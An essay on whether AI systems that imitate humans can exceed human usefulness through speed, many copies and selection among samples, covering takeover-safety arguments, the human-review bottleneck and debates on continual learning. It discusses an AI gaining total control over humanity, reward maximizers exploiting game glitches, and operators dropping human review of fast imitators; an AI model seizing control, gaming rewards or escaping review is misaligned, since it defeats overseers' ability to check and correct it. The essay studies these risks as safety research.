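# Getting more than human usefulness from AI that imitates humans: speed, copies and selection among samples

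## What a human imitator is, and why its usefulness seems limited

Imitation learning is a way of building an AI system from records of what people do. Developers collect many examples of what a person or group saw and then did, and they fit a model that predicts the next action. Then they let the model act on its own predictions. The result is a human imitator, a system that acts as that person or group would in the same situation, with no reward to maximize. Researchers who worry about very capable AI like the idea because a system that behaves like an ordinary, decent person should be about as dangerous as one. The drawback is that it should also be only about as useful as that person.

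Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, treat the person (the "demonstrator") and the imitator as the same kind of mathematical object, a policy. A policy takes everything that has happened so far, the history $h$, and returns a probability for each possible next action $a$. Write $\pi^d$ for the demonstrator's policy and $\pi^i$ for the imitator's. The imitation is exact, or faithful, when

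$$\pi^i(a \mid h) = \pi^d(a \mid h) \quad \text{for every action } a \text{ and every history } h.$$

A human imitator has to match probabilities because people's choices vary. The toy example in the same paper is a woman who picks restaurants for a travel agency's clients. The clients want variety, and she provides it by feel, but she could not write down how often she picks each restaurant. A system that always picked her favourite would imitate her badly.

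A smaller example is enough for most purposes. Suppose someone asks an engineer how to get more running time out of a factory pump that keeps stopping. If she met the question afresh many times, she would give one of four answers:

| Answer | Probability | Extra running hours this month |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the filter | 60% | 10 |
| "I don't know" | 29% | 0 |
| Redesign the intake | 10% | 60 |
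| Disable the pressure cut-off | 1% | 90 |

The last answer keeps the pump running all month but may burst it next year. The middle column is the base distribution, which gives the probability that an imitator of the engineer produces each possible output when nothing selects among its samples. If the imitation is exact, these probabilities are the same for her and the machine. The machine gives the excellent answer one time in ten and recommends something reckless one time in a hundred because she does.

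### Zero optimization pressure

Optimization pressure means how far a procedure moves probability away from the base distribution towards outputs that score highly. Let the score be the hours in the right-hand column. There are two convenient gauges. The probability ratio is the largest factor by which the procedure makes any output more likely than it was. The KL divergence is an average: for a base distribution $b$ and a new distribution $p$,

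$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, b) = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{b(x)},$$

in units that information theorists call nats. An exact imitator has a ratio of 1 and a divergence of 0, whatever the score. Nothing has moved. A system that always gives the top-scoring answer disables the cut-off every time, which is a ratio of 100 and a divergence of $\ln 100$, about 4.6 nats. A system that always redesigns the intake has a ratio of 10 and a divergence of about 2.3 nats, and everyone is pleased with it. So pressure is not harm. It makes the outcome depend on the score, where before it depended on the engineer.

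These gauges are a choice. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, said it was not yet clear how to measure optimization at all. Measuring distance from a human avoids that difficulty but leaves out whatever optimizing the human does. The engineer has goals and makes plans, and an exact imitator reproduces her planning along with the rest of her behavior. Zero pressure therefore means only that the machine adds no optimization of its own.

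Reward maximizers, by contrast, are trained towards whatever behaviour earns a higher score on a measure their designers specify, whether or not a human would behave that way. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that learns a video game from its points total. If it finds a glitch that yields points, it will exploit the glitch and ignore the game, and a more capable learner finds more glitches. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) write that developers train reward maximizers to be "as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". They would have regulators restrict the reward maximizers that plan over long periods.

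### The inherited-safety argument

What Cohen and Hutter claim for imitators is fairly specific. They argue that a sufficiently advanced imitator would very probably not gain total control over humanity and then cause or allow human extinction. The argument is short:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. If some human did, very few people in that position would accept human extinction.
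3. An advanced imitator imitates humans well, because likeness to humans is the thing its training optimizes.
4. An imitator that took control and let humanity die would therefore be a terrible imitation on two counts, and easy to tell from a human. So it very probably will not happen.

They think this puts the burden of proof on anyone who predicts disaster. Training an imitator involves plenty of optimization, but all of it is directed at faithful imitation, which would be safe if achieved, so critics need to explain carefully how training would fail to achieve it. Their paper answers six such explanations, but whether training really produces a faithful imitator remains disputed.

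If the imitation is exact, the third premise is true by definition. When two policies agree at every history, any course of events has the same probability whether the machine or the person chooses the actions, provided that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

Cohen and colleagues proved a weaker version for an imitator that starts without knowing how the person behaves. Their learner keeps a shortlist of hypotheses about the person's behavior. It gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis on the shortlist gives it, and it uses the remaining probability to let the person decide instead. In the travel-agency example, the learner started with about half a million hypotheses. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client ever quit. The general theorem bounds the probability of bad events, so an event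 that would be extremely unlikely with the person acting throughout stays unlikely with the learner acting. However, the bound falls slowly as the event gets rarer under the person. The proof also needs the initial hypotheses to include the true description of the person, which Cohen and colleagues admit is infeasible in many real settings.

The first premise deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Nobody has taken control of humanity, but that could be because people do not want to or because they cannot. Inability surely explains much of it. Plenty of people have wanted more power than they got, and nobody has ever had the option of total control and turned it down, so there is no record of what people do with that option. A defender of the premise can reply that most people's appetite for wealth and power levels off, and that people usually gain power gradually. That may be true,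 but it is a guess about motives, and much weaker support than the historical fact that nobody has taken control. The second premise is stronger, because extinction would kill the ruler's own family and friends, and it is hard to think of many people who would accept that.

For one copy at human speed, the question can stay open. The imitator has the engineer's abilities as well as her wishes, so if she could not conquer the world, neither can it. If someone gives the imitator abilities she never had, the argument needs the stronger claim that she would behave well with those abilities too. The theorem has a similar limit. It compares a period in which the person acts with the same period in which the imitator acts in her place. A thousand copies of one engineer working at once have no human counterpart for that comparison, unless the demonstrator was a group of a thousand people.

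### What exists in 2026

The closest existing thing to a general human imitator is a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict text, before any training with rewards. It outputs a probability distribution over what a human writer might put next. It therefore imitates people in general, or whoever seems likely to have written the text so far, which is some way from imitating one trusted engineer.

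There is decent evidence that base models predict some human behaviour better than the products made from them. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of models, each a base model and a version from the same provider with further training. They gave both models the record of a game up to a human player's choice, then correlated the probabilities each model assigned to the options with what the player did. The data were 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation and repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The base model's probabilities correlated better with the players' choices in 213 of 235 valid comparisons, a ratio of nearly ten to one. The ratio was still five to one when both models received identical plain prompts, so the prompt format does not explain the gap.

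The result reversed in simpler settings. The further-trained versions won about four to one on one-shot games and about two to one on choices between lotteries. They also did better in the first round of the long games, before the players had any history with each other. Shapira and colleagues think the further training pulls predictions towards behaviour that people approve of. This improves predictions where people behave roughly as theory recommends and makes them worse where people bluff and retaliate.

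A win here means only that one model's probabilities correlated better with human choices than another's. Exact imitation is a much stricter standard, since it requires the model's probabilities to equal the human ones. Still, the results suggest, as expected, that further training moves the model away from the human distribution, and that in extended dealings between people it mostly makes the model worse at matching human choices.

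The leading systems in use have all had such training. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe every cutting-edge language model as a reinforcement learner, that is, a system trained to obtain reward, with a penalty on its KL divergence from a base policy that only predicts. Developers thus start with something like an imitator, and the reward moves the system away from it while the penalty limits how far it goes. The same paper warns that the results can be very bad if the reward differs, even rarely, from what the designers want. When such a system does something impressive or alarming, the cause may be the imitation, the reward training or some interaction of the two, so its successes and failures are both weak evidence about faithful imitators.

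### The ceiling, and three ways past it

One exact copy of the engineer, running at her speed, does what she does, so it matches her on every measure of performance. On the pump question, for example, her answers and the copy's both gain 12.9 hours a month on average (the probabilities times the hours, added up). The copy can still save labour, as the imitator in the travel agency does by freeing the woman's time. But it will never solve a problem that the engineer would never solve.

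Imitation may not even be an easy way to reach human-level performance. Taylor and colleagues consider an engineer designing a new type of jet engine. To imitate her, a system might need a detailed model of her psychology, and building that model could be considerably harder than training a system to do the engineering directly.

An imitator can be made more useful without training it on a reward by running it faster, running many copies together, or drawing many samples from it and keeping the best. *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019), an online proposal by Michael Cohen, relies only on the first two. Cohen wanted to know whether enough imitators, thinking much faster than people, could stop anyone from building an unfriendly superhuman AI, either by forming a "singleton" (a single authority with effective control over the world) or through global coordination and preventive policing. To collect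 training data, he would put groups of people in houses with a computer, show them text, images and video, and record what they type. The imitators would then write code, monitor computers and individuals, make money and manage other imitators. He expected each imitator to be a weak, conservative and lazy optimizer, because humans are.

One commenter's objection shows how limited each copy is. The objection compares a reward maximizer with an imitator, each able to model one human perfectly, when both are set to phishing, which here means getting someone to open a malicious file. The maximizer models the victim and tries out messages on the model until one works. The imitator has to use its perfect model on the human attacker, so it has only the attacker's rough idea of the victim. Cohen accepted that the maximizer would do better at an arbitrary task, but he bet that human-level work would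 be enough in sufficient quantity.

Cohen was "pretty sure" that seven billion copies would be enough. That would provide one monitor for each person alive, with some leeway because one monitor could probably watch ten people. He thought that a thousand might turn out to be enough, or that ten might earn the money to pay for more, but he was not ready to defend a number that small. With seven billion copies, his case for safety rests less on the good nature of the people imitated and more on the operators, who control everything the imitators see and can easily reward or punish them. Cohen compared this to keeping power over a vast number of humans, which he thought history had shown to be a solvable problem. The commenter doubted that anyone had a robust solution, and worried about what holding such power would do to the humans at the top.

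A faster engineer and a thousand engineers each still answer from the engineer's own distribution, at least until their surroundings change what they see. Selection among samples, the remaining way, changes that distribution by keeping only the best answer. Safer variants such as quantilizers, which pick at random from the better outputs, limit the change but don't remove it. In twenty answers to the pump question, the chance that at least one is the redesigned intake is about 88%. The chance that at least one disables the cut-off is about 18%, and whenever that answer appears, it has the highest score and is the one kept.

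## Running the imitator faster than a human thinks

Suppose the engineer's imitator runs a hundred times faster than she thinks. It goes through the same thoughts in the same order and reaches each answer with the same probability, but it does an hour of her thinking in 36 seconds. A problem that would take her thirty years of steady work takes the imitator less than four months.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished being faster from being cleverer. *Speed superintelligence*, a wiki entry by Pablo based on the book, defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, defines a quality superintelligence as a system that is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. A sped-up exact imitator of a human is a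 speed superintelligence, and running it faster never makes it a quality superintelligence.

Enough speed is arguably equivalent to greater intelligence. A person with a pencil and unlimited patience can carry out the steps of any computer program, including the program of a far more intelligent machine, so with enough speed she can do whatever that machine does. This is right in principle, but she would need vastly more than a hundredfold speed-up, and somebody would have to give her the program. Speed also preserves the safety of relying on a human only when she is thinking for herself. When she carries out steps she doesn't understand, her judgement and decency have no effect on the result, which is as dangerous as the program.

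Within that limit, speed provides something that extra people can't. The essay *How large of an army could you make*, which estimates how many copies of a human-level AI its developers could run, illustrates this with a mathematical olympiad problem. A billion people with one second each have no chance of solving it, but one person with a billion seconds, about 31 years, should find it easy. Much research is serial in the same way, since each result depends on earlier ones.

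### Waiting for the world

Most projects also contain steps that no amount of fast thinking shortens, such as the delivery of a part or a month's trial of a pump. Amdahl's law, which computer architects use to work out what a faster component does for a whole machine, gives the overall gain. If a fraction $p$ of the project is thought and the thought runs $s$ times faster, the whole project runs faster by a factor of

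$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

If a project takes a human 100 days, with 90 spent thinking and 10 spent waiting, an imitator running at 100 times human speed would finish the thinking in 0.9 days but still wait 10. The project would take 10.9 days, which is about 9 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking would only increase the speedup to 10 times.

| Share of the project spent waiting | Overall gain at 100× | Gain at unlimited speed |
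|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 91 | 1,000 |

Pure mathematics presumably belongs near the bottom of the table and pump repair near the top. But the shares are not fixed. An engineer who would normally try three repairs for a month each could spend a year of her own time working out which repair to try, and then wait one month instead of three. So the law understates the gain wherever thought can replace trial and error, if we apply it to the project as a slow person would run it.

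Human review counts as waiting too. If the 10 days in the example are the time that people take to read and approve the imitator's work, dropping the review turns a 9-fold gain into a 100-fold one, which gives anyone in a hurry a reason to drop it. Michael Cohen's case for the safety of billions of imitators relied on operators who control what the imitators see. Those operators think at ordinary speed, so a faster imitator increases the share of the project's time spent waiting for them, and with it the temptation to do without them.

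Running faster also exposes the imitator to waits that human engineers never experience. At 100 times human speed, a one-month pump trial lasts more than eight years for the imitator. Operators can avoid this by pausing it until the readings arrive, which also saves computing power. Delays in conversation are harder to handle. A colleague who takes five seconds to reply leaves the imitator waiting for eight minutes, and if operators pause it, they lose thinking time that may be the reason they wanted the speed.

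### Speed selects nothing

A faster processor produces answers sooner without changing their probabilities, so an exact imitator stays exact at any speed. If someone asks the fast imitator the pump question a thousand times, about ten of the answers will still disable the pressure cut-off. The probability ratio is still 1 and the KL divergence 0.

Running the imitator faster increases the number of bad answers per day, even though each answer is as safe as the human's. An engineer who answers ten such questions a day recommends something reckless about once every ten days. If her imitator works without pause at 100 times her speed, it does so about ten times a day. Whoever has to catch the reckless answers also has a hundred times as much to read.

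The claim that speed selects nothing is harder to defend when the person being imitated would spend extra time searching. In an hour, the engineer offers the first sensible idea. An imitator running at 100 times her speed has a hundred hours of thinking in that hour, so it may list twenty ideas, work through the consequences of each and recommend the best. Suppose it then recommends redesigning the intake 80% of the time, while she recommends it 10% of the time after an hour's thought. That recommendation is now 8 times as likely as in her one-hour answers, so some optimization has clearly taken place.

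The baseline for the ratio is the imitated engineer with a hundred hours to think. She would also recommend the redesign 80% of the time, so the ratio is 1. This is the right baseline for the safety argument, which claims that the machine does what she would do in the same situation, and her time to think is part of that situation. It also matters that she chooses among the ideas herself. Twenty ideas may well include the one about the cut-off. A program that sorts ideas by running hours would keep it, but she would notice that the pump might burst, because her search uses everything she knows and cares about, including things that nobody thought to put in a score.

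A sped-up imitator is only as safe as the woman it imitates. If she wants to embezzle from the factory, a century of planning gives her a better scheme. If she is honest but has a blind spot, she may spend the century building on the mistakes it causes. In *Alignment proposal* (2025), a research plan that uses imitation as one step, Cole Wyeth and Abram Demski observe that people usually trust that more time to think would benefit them. They add that knowing how this works would be significant progress on the alignment problem, which suggests that little is known about it.

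Speed is also an ability that the imitated person never had, and someone who can think for eight minutes between an opponent's sentences is harder to keep in check. A commenter on the proposal argued that people cooperate fairly well while their power is roughly comparable, but that the record is dreadful when a few become much more powerful than the rest. Wyeth replied that humans have got along so far, and that he wants to augment many people so that no small group gains too much power. That is sensible, but it makes safety depend on how widely the fast imitators are spread. If one company has the only fast imitator, safety depends on how this particular person handles a large advantage, and nobody can check that against her past.

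### A life longer than any human life

At 100 times human speed, an imitator can do a forty-year career's work in less than five months. After ten years, it has run for the equivalent of a thousand human years. No human has lived that long, so it is unclear what an exact imitation of the engineer would do in her thousandth year.

Exact imitation is undefined for a run of a thousand years, because no person has a history that long. One could stipulate that the imitator should do what the person would do if she stayed healthy for a thousand years, but then someone has to decide how much she would remember, whether she would get bored, and how centuries alone would affect her. Two imitators could be consistent with every fact about every human who ever lived and still behave completely differently in year 1,000. Neither would be wrong, since there is no human behavior to compare them with. This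 problem is separate from the small errors of an inexact copy, which accumulate over a long run.

Problems arise well before a thousand years. People change their minds about important things, and an exact imitator reproduces the change. *Alignment proposal* suggests that a person can learn to make better decisions without coming into conflict with her future self. One reader replied that this contradicts common experience, and described rejecting a lot of state propaganda and ending up quite opposed to an earlier self. That reader presumably thinks the change was an improvement, but an operator who had vetted the earlier self might disagree. If the operators approve of the engineer at 35 and run her imitator at 100 times her speed, after half a year it will be imitating her at 85, a version of her that nobody has vetted.

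The obvious remedy is to stop each run after a week, or a year, of the imitator's own time and start again from the original state. This keeps each run within the range of real human lives and preserves much of the gain in speed, since a year of thought still takes less than four days. But each restart erases whatever the imitator learned during the run, apart from the notes it leaves for its successor. The size of that loss depends on how much of learning can be captured in notes, a question close to the centre of a long argument between Wyeth and Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies AI that learns as brains do.

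### A million copies of Joe

The argument took place in 2025 in the comments under *Alignment proposal*. The plan starts with a human who takes advice from a slightly more intelligent AI, under a protocol meant to make the advice safe to follow. Developers record what the pair does and train a successor to imitate the record. The successor then takes over the human's role, with a somewhat smarter adviser, and the process repeats. For the safety of the imitation step Wyeth relied on Cohen and Hutter. (He has since added a note that he doubts the plan is workable, because it is hard to limit how much computation an adviser has in effect done in advance during its training.)

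Byrnes objected that imitation captures a snapshot of a person but not how the person figures out new things over weeks and months. He pointed to base models, which are strong in areas that humans already understand but do not change their own weights (the stored numbers that determine a model's behaviour) when they work something out. He therefore thought that a single step of imitation would lose the human's ability to learn, and that the plan would never recover.

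Wyeth answered that humans learn, so a sufficiently good imitation of a human also learns. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment about AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. In it, AlphaZero trains up to grandmaster strength, an Elo rating of 2500, and a language-model-style network is then trained on the full record of its improvement from zero. Both men thought that this network, with its weights frozen, could not continue the improvement to 3500, far beyond any human. Wyeth did think that a future imitation learner could do it, given access to the chess simulator and about as many games as AlphaZero would have needed. Byrnes thought this was no more plausible than an imitator developing a half-understood science into a clearly understood one.

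Gwern, another commenter, thought that Byrnes overrated the difficulty, because a language model could write out a Go position, list 14 moves and 14 replies to each, revise its estimates of who is winning, and train on the revised estimates. Byrnes did not really dispute that this might work. But Gwern's scheme changes the model's weights, and the rule for changing them has nothing to do with copying a person.

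The safety half of Byrnes's objection was that an imitator with a separate learning system attached is only partly a product of imitation, and that system may change the imitator's goals over time. His example was a Pac-Man player trained to imitate people who were all very nice to the ghosts. If the player then keeps learning by a rule that rewards points, it will soon stop being nice to the ghosts. Cohen and Hutter's argument applies only to the imitator as it was before this further learning.

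Wyeth said he had no such attachment in mind. He wanted a system trained solely to imitate, with better methods and over longer periods, so that it would learn because humans do, and in the same way. When Byrnes asked what would change the weights, they arrived at a picture both could work with. In this picture, training searches a large family of possible learning algorithms, which includes human learning, for the one whose behaviour matches a particular adult, Joe. The match includes how Joe learns, so the resulting system keeps learning as Joe would, without anyone adding a separate goal.

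Byrnes then asked why anyone would need the rest of the plan. Given such an imitation of Joe, the developers could run a million copies at 100 times human speed and have them work together on the dangers of AI. Wyeth gave three replies:

1. It may be hard to imitate a human faithfully for 1,000 years, and it isn't clear what the right answer would be.
2. Many shorter runs in parallel would be powerful, but presumably much less capable than easier ways of building AI.
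3. At some point one wants a plan for going qualitatively past human level.

These replies don't undermine most of Byrnes's suggestion. A million copies at that speed do 100 million person-years of work in a calendar year. If the operators stopped every copy after a forty-year career, they would still get 40 million person-years of work in under five months, without having to predict what Joe would do at age 900. The second reply is that a project that uses only imitators may lose to one that doesn't. That is a serious worry, but it doesn't show that the million Joes would fail at their task. The third reply is true by definition, because speed is not quality, but it matters only if the task needs abilities that no Joe would develop in a career.

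The argument therefore depends on whether developers could ever build an imitation of Joe that keeps learning, which Byrnes (2026) doubts in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. He grants that language models can imitate Joe as he is today, and Joe after a month of studying introductory category theory (a branch of abstract mathematics). But he argues that they can't imitate the month of learning itself, at least not in a way that would extend to Joe spending years building a new field. The imitator's weights are frozen after training, so it has to use only temporary activity inside the network to reproduce what happens in a learner whose weights change over millions of steps. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out where those steps lead is to take them, which means running the learning algorithm itself. He acknowledges that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing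 power would avoid this problem.

If Byrnes is right, running an imitator at 100 times human speed is worth much less than it sounds. He expects that a group of human geniuses, sealed away with a virtual world for the equivalent of a century, would produce entirely new sciences and schools of philosophy. Frozen imitators sealed away for the same time would start each day without anything they had learned on the days before. He grants that future models might match the humans over a single minute, because people don't learn much in a minute either.

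One commenter replied that a language model can build up understanding over a long text by writing notes to itself. Byrnes compared this to giving a 15-year-old notes instead of the twenty years it takes to become an expert. As a test, he proposed training a model on data with all linear algebra removed, giving it several linear algebra textbooks in its prompt, and asking for progress beyond them. He predicts the model would fail because it must make sense of every unfamiliar concept afresh each time it produces a word, in a fixed and fairly small number of steps. The commenter thought that well-chosen notes could let a model reuse what it had already worked out. Nobody had run the experiment, so both views remain educated guesses.

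A different commenter made what seems the better criticism, that the argument is specific to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces its next word, whether it learned by imitation or from rewards. A network with a large internal state that carries over from step to step could in principle update that state the way a learner updates its weights. Byrnes accepted the principle but strongly doubted that anyone could train such a network at a useful scale. The evidence on either side is thin. One reader trained a small network to imitate 50-step runs of a simple algorithm for choosing among slot machines, and reported that it kept learning successfully to step 100. Byrnes has looked at published experiments in which networks imitate other networks' learning, and says he has found none where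 the imitator discovers better strategies than those it was shown. A commenter who offered a counterexample later admitted misreading its main graph.

By definition, exact imitation covers every history, including one in which Joe has just spent a month on category theory, so an imitator that doesn't learn as Joe does is not exact. Assuming exact imitation therefore means assuming that the imitator learns like Wyeth's Joe, and that its values change however Joe's would as he learns. Byrnes questions whether pure imitation can achieve this, and worries that, if it can't, people will be tempted to add a learning rule that the safety argument doesn't cover.

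### The imitation plateau

If imitation does reach roughly human level, it may stay there for a while. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment theory, called this possibility an "imitation plateau" in an online comment from around the time of GPT-3 (2020). She argued that some learning algorithms work well only when the truth is among the hypotheses they can represent. With enough computing power, those hypotheses could include a model of a human mind, but the whole world is far too complicated to represent this way. Such an algorithm would be a poor scientist if it had to learn about the world directly, but it could learn to imitate a scientist who can cope with the world's complexity.

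Human-level AI could therefore arrive while developers still lack some ingredient of general intelligence and don't know how to go further. Automation would be widespread, but AI would advance little or no further. Kosoy thought some superhuman performance could still come from running the imitation faster, removing the noise in human behaviour, and choosing the starting conditions, for example by simulating the person on a good day. Only the first method relies purely on speed. Removing noise changes the probabilities of the answers, and simulating a good day means choosing which version of the person to imitate.

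Another commenter replied that the plateau lasts only if nobody can run the imitators faster than human speed and the imitators stay less effective than very clever humans. Otherwise they would speed up technology in general, including AI research, and so end the plateau. The outcome depends on how much computing power is available when the first good imitator appears. Kosoy largely agreed, and added that training usually takes far more computation than running the finished model, so the hardware that trained the first human-level imitator could immediately run it well above human speed.

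This doesn't affect her other reason for expecting a plateau. Training an imitator to think coherently for longer may take more data, because a person's behaviour over a long episode reflects many outside influences that the model can't represent, and only more examples average them out. Good data on competent AI researchers is also scarcer than data on people in general. So there might be imitators for jobs that need an hour of coherent thought long before there are any for research that needs a year of it. Running an hour-long imitator faster would produce more hour-long pieces of work, but it wouldn't let the imitator think coherently for a year.

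### How many copies a training budget could run

Kosoy's point about training costs lends itself to arithmetic. Let $C$ be the computation used in training, counted in basic arithmetic operations, and let $T$ be the length of the training run in seconds. The hardware then performs $C/T$ operations per second. If one second of the imitator's thought takes $f$ operations, the same hardware can afterwards run $N$ copies at $s$ times human speed, where

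$$N \times s = \frac{C}{T f}.$$

*How large of an army could you make* uses $f = 10^{17}$, taken from a forecast of the first AI systems able to transform the economy, and assumes a 60-day training run. For 2050, it estimates around 1,000,000 copies running at 100 times human speed. These figures imply $10^{25}$ operations per second, or about $5 \times 10^{31}$ operations over the training run. The copies would do about 270,000 years of work a day. The essay puts the number of AI researchers in the world at 200,000 and calculates that together they do about 547 years of work a day.

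The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Holden Karnofsky, another forecaster, assumes $10^{14}$ operations per second of thought, which would turn the million copies into a billion. A training run of $10^{27}$ operations, with $f$ still at $10^{17}$, would use enough compute to run 19 copies at 100 times human speed. The essay's 80% range spans three to six orders of magnitude, depending on the year. The essay also warns that the first human-level system might be large and inefficient, if combining many runs of a smaller model is the cheapest way to reach that level.

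The hardware used to train an imitator can run many copies of it afterwards. To learn from 10,000 years of recorded human behaviour in 60 days, the hardware has to run the model through those records at about 61,000 times human speed. Once training ends, it can run at least 61,000 copies at ordinary speed, or 610 at 100 times that speed, provided that each second of thought takes no more computation in use than in training. If the model needed only a few years of records, the hardware required to train it in 60 days could run far fewer copies.

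Electricity would not be much of an obstacle. By the essay's figures, running an hour of human-level thought on an existing Google chip costs $3.13, with power at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The formula treats copies and speed as interchangeable, but a single copy can go only as fast as its longest chain of dependent steps allows. The essay estimates this limit in two ways. First, at most about 2,000 nerve signals can follow one another in a brain in one second, and a modern processor core could do the corresponding arithmetic between 60,000 and 6,000,000 times faster, though delays in memory and networks would lower that figure. Second, the language model Chinchilla needs about 0.7 milliseconds for one pass through its network, so it writes about a thousand times faster than a person types. Typing speed is a poor measure of thinking speed, so 100 times human speed is a cautious guess. Up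 to the real limit, the owners can choose between more speed and more copies. The hardware that runs a million engineers at 100 times human speed could instead run 100 million at human speed, which would be better only if the work can be divided among them.

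## Averaging and voting over many copies

Copies of the engineer can be useful even if nobody divides the work among them. The operators can ask every copy the same question, keep the copies from communicating, and combine the answers. The copies' random mistakes tend to cancel, so the combined answer can be better than the engineer's own.

Numbers are the simplest case. Suppose the engineer estimates how many months a pump has left. Her estimates are three months too high on average, and they scatter around that average with a standard deviation of six months. If $n$ copies each make an estimate and a program takes the mean, the expected squared error is

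$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n},$$

where $b = 3$ is her bias and $\sigma = 6$ is the scatter. One copy is typically off by 6.7 months, a hundred copies together by 3.1, and a million copies by 3. Averaging removes the scatter but leaves the optimism, because every copy imitates the same optimist.

### The jury theorem

For a question with one right and one wrong answer, voting does the work of averaging. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its two premises: every voter is right with the same probability $p$, which is above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of each other. It follows that a larger (odd-numbered) group is more likely to reach the right majority decision, and that this probability approaches 1 as the group grows. For an odd number $n$ of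 voters it is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

| Each voter is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 51% | 53% | 58% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% |

A vote therefore amplifies whatever tendency the voters have. A majority vote of 101 people is nearly always right if each person is right 60% of the time, and nearly always wrong if each is right 40% of the time.

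The threshold of one half applies only when there are two options. With more options, the right answer only has to be more common than each wrong one. If the engineer identifies a fault correctly 30% of the time and spreads her mistakes evenly over ten other diagnoses, at 7% each, a large vote will almost always pick the right diagnosis. Voting helps less when a right answer can take many forms. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting over five samples added only 2 percentage points on a set of short programming problems, because correct programs differ and so split the vote.

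### Why copies of one mind gain less

Copies are ideal jurors in the sense that one copy's random error on a given question has no effect on another's answer, since the operators sample each answer independently from the same distribution. But because the copies share that distribution, they also share any misconception the engineer has about the question.

The size of the gain depends on how her mistakes are spread over the questions. Each row below describes an engineer who is right 60% of the time overall.

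| How often she is right | Vote of 101 copies is right |
|---|---|
| 60% of the time on every question | 98% |
| 80% of the time on seven questions in ten, 13% on the rest | 70% |
| Always on six questions in ten, never on the rest | 60% |

Condorcet's arithmetic applies only to the top row. In the other two, adding copies doesn't help, because the vote is right only where her most common answer is right. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call this limit the "modal ceiling". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes much the same limit for human juries. Jurors all see the same witnesses, so if the witnesses lie convincingly, even a jury of a million will convict the wrong person.

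One can put a rough number on the sharing. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two copies' being right, taken over all the questions. Then $n$ copies are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent voters, and never more than $1/\rho$. For the engineer in the middle row, $\rho$ is about 0.39, so her 101 copies are worth about two and a half voters. Bay and Yearick caution that this number measures how precisely the samples reveal her overall accuracy, and that a separate limit governs which answer wins. The caution is right: three independent voters at 60% would be right 65% of the time, and her copies manage 70%.

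Real language models give results similar to the middle row. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 answers from each of two small models to each of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other, but it lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for the first model and 65.7% for the second. The averages rose because accuracy improved greatly on a few questions, on some by more than 60 percentage points. These models have had training beyond pure prediction, so they are not pure imitators, but the arithmetic of voting is the same for any source of samples.

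Strong agreement was not much evidence of truth either. In the group of questions where the weaker model's samples agreed most, the winning answer was right only 28.6% of the time, less often than in the group where they agreed least. On hard questions, operators can learn from a near-unanimous vote of copies what the imitated person firmly believes, but they need some other reason to think she is right.

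A crowd of different people should do better than copies of one person, since their misconceptions differ. How much better depends on how varied they are, and the evidence from different language models is discouraging. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models used to grade answers was equivalent to two independent votes. People are presumably more varied than models trained on much the same text, but they also learn from the same textbooks.

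The operators can make copies of one person a little more varied by giving them different inputs. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) built three classifiers of speakers at city council meetings from a single model, each with a different form of input. Their individual accuracies were 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7%, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. Three classifiers with the same accuracies but independent errors would have reached about 94%. Different inputs help with mistakes that depend on how someone presents the question, but they can't remove a mistaken belief that the engineer would bring to every presentation.

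### Imitating one person or many

Most imitators learn from many people, which changes what they can gain. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, models an imitator that learns from people's written answers. Suppose there is only one person, she writes down everything she has observed, and the imitator generalizes just as she does. The imitator then answers every question exactly as she would and gains nothing. If her answers contain random noise, an imitator that gives her average answer does better than she does, though it is no longer an exact imitator, because an exact imitator would reproduce the noise.

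An imitator trained on two people can combine what they know. The following example adapts Cunningham's algebra to a pump with two valves. Suppose one engineer has seen the pump deliver 100 litres a minute with both valves open and 90 with the left valve closed. Her colleague has also seen it deliver 100 with both open, and 80 with the right valve closed. Neither knows what happens when both are closed. An imitator trained on both records can work out that the pump would deliver 70 litres a minute, provided that closing both valves reduces the flow by the sum of their separate effects.

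This gain also goes beyond exact imitation. Asked about two closed valves, each engineer would guess, and a faithful copy of either would make the same guess. The imitator gets the right answer because it fills a gap in the records with a rule of its own, which the inherited-safety argument doesn't cover. The rule here is addition, which is harmless, but this would matter for a question where the two engineers' judgement was the safeguard.

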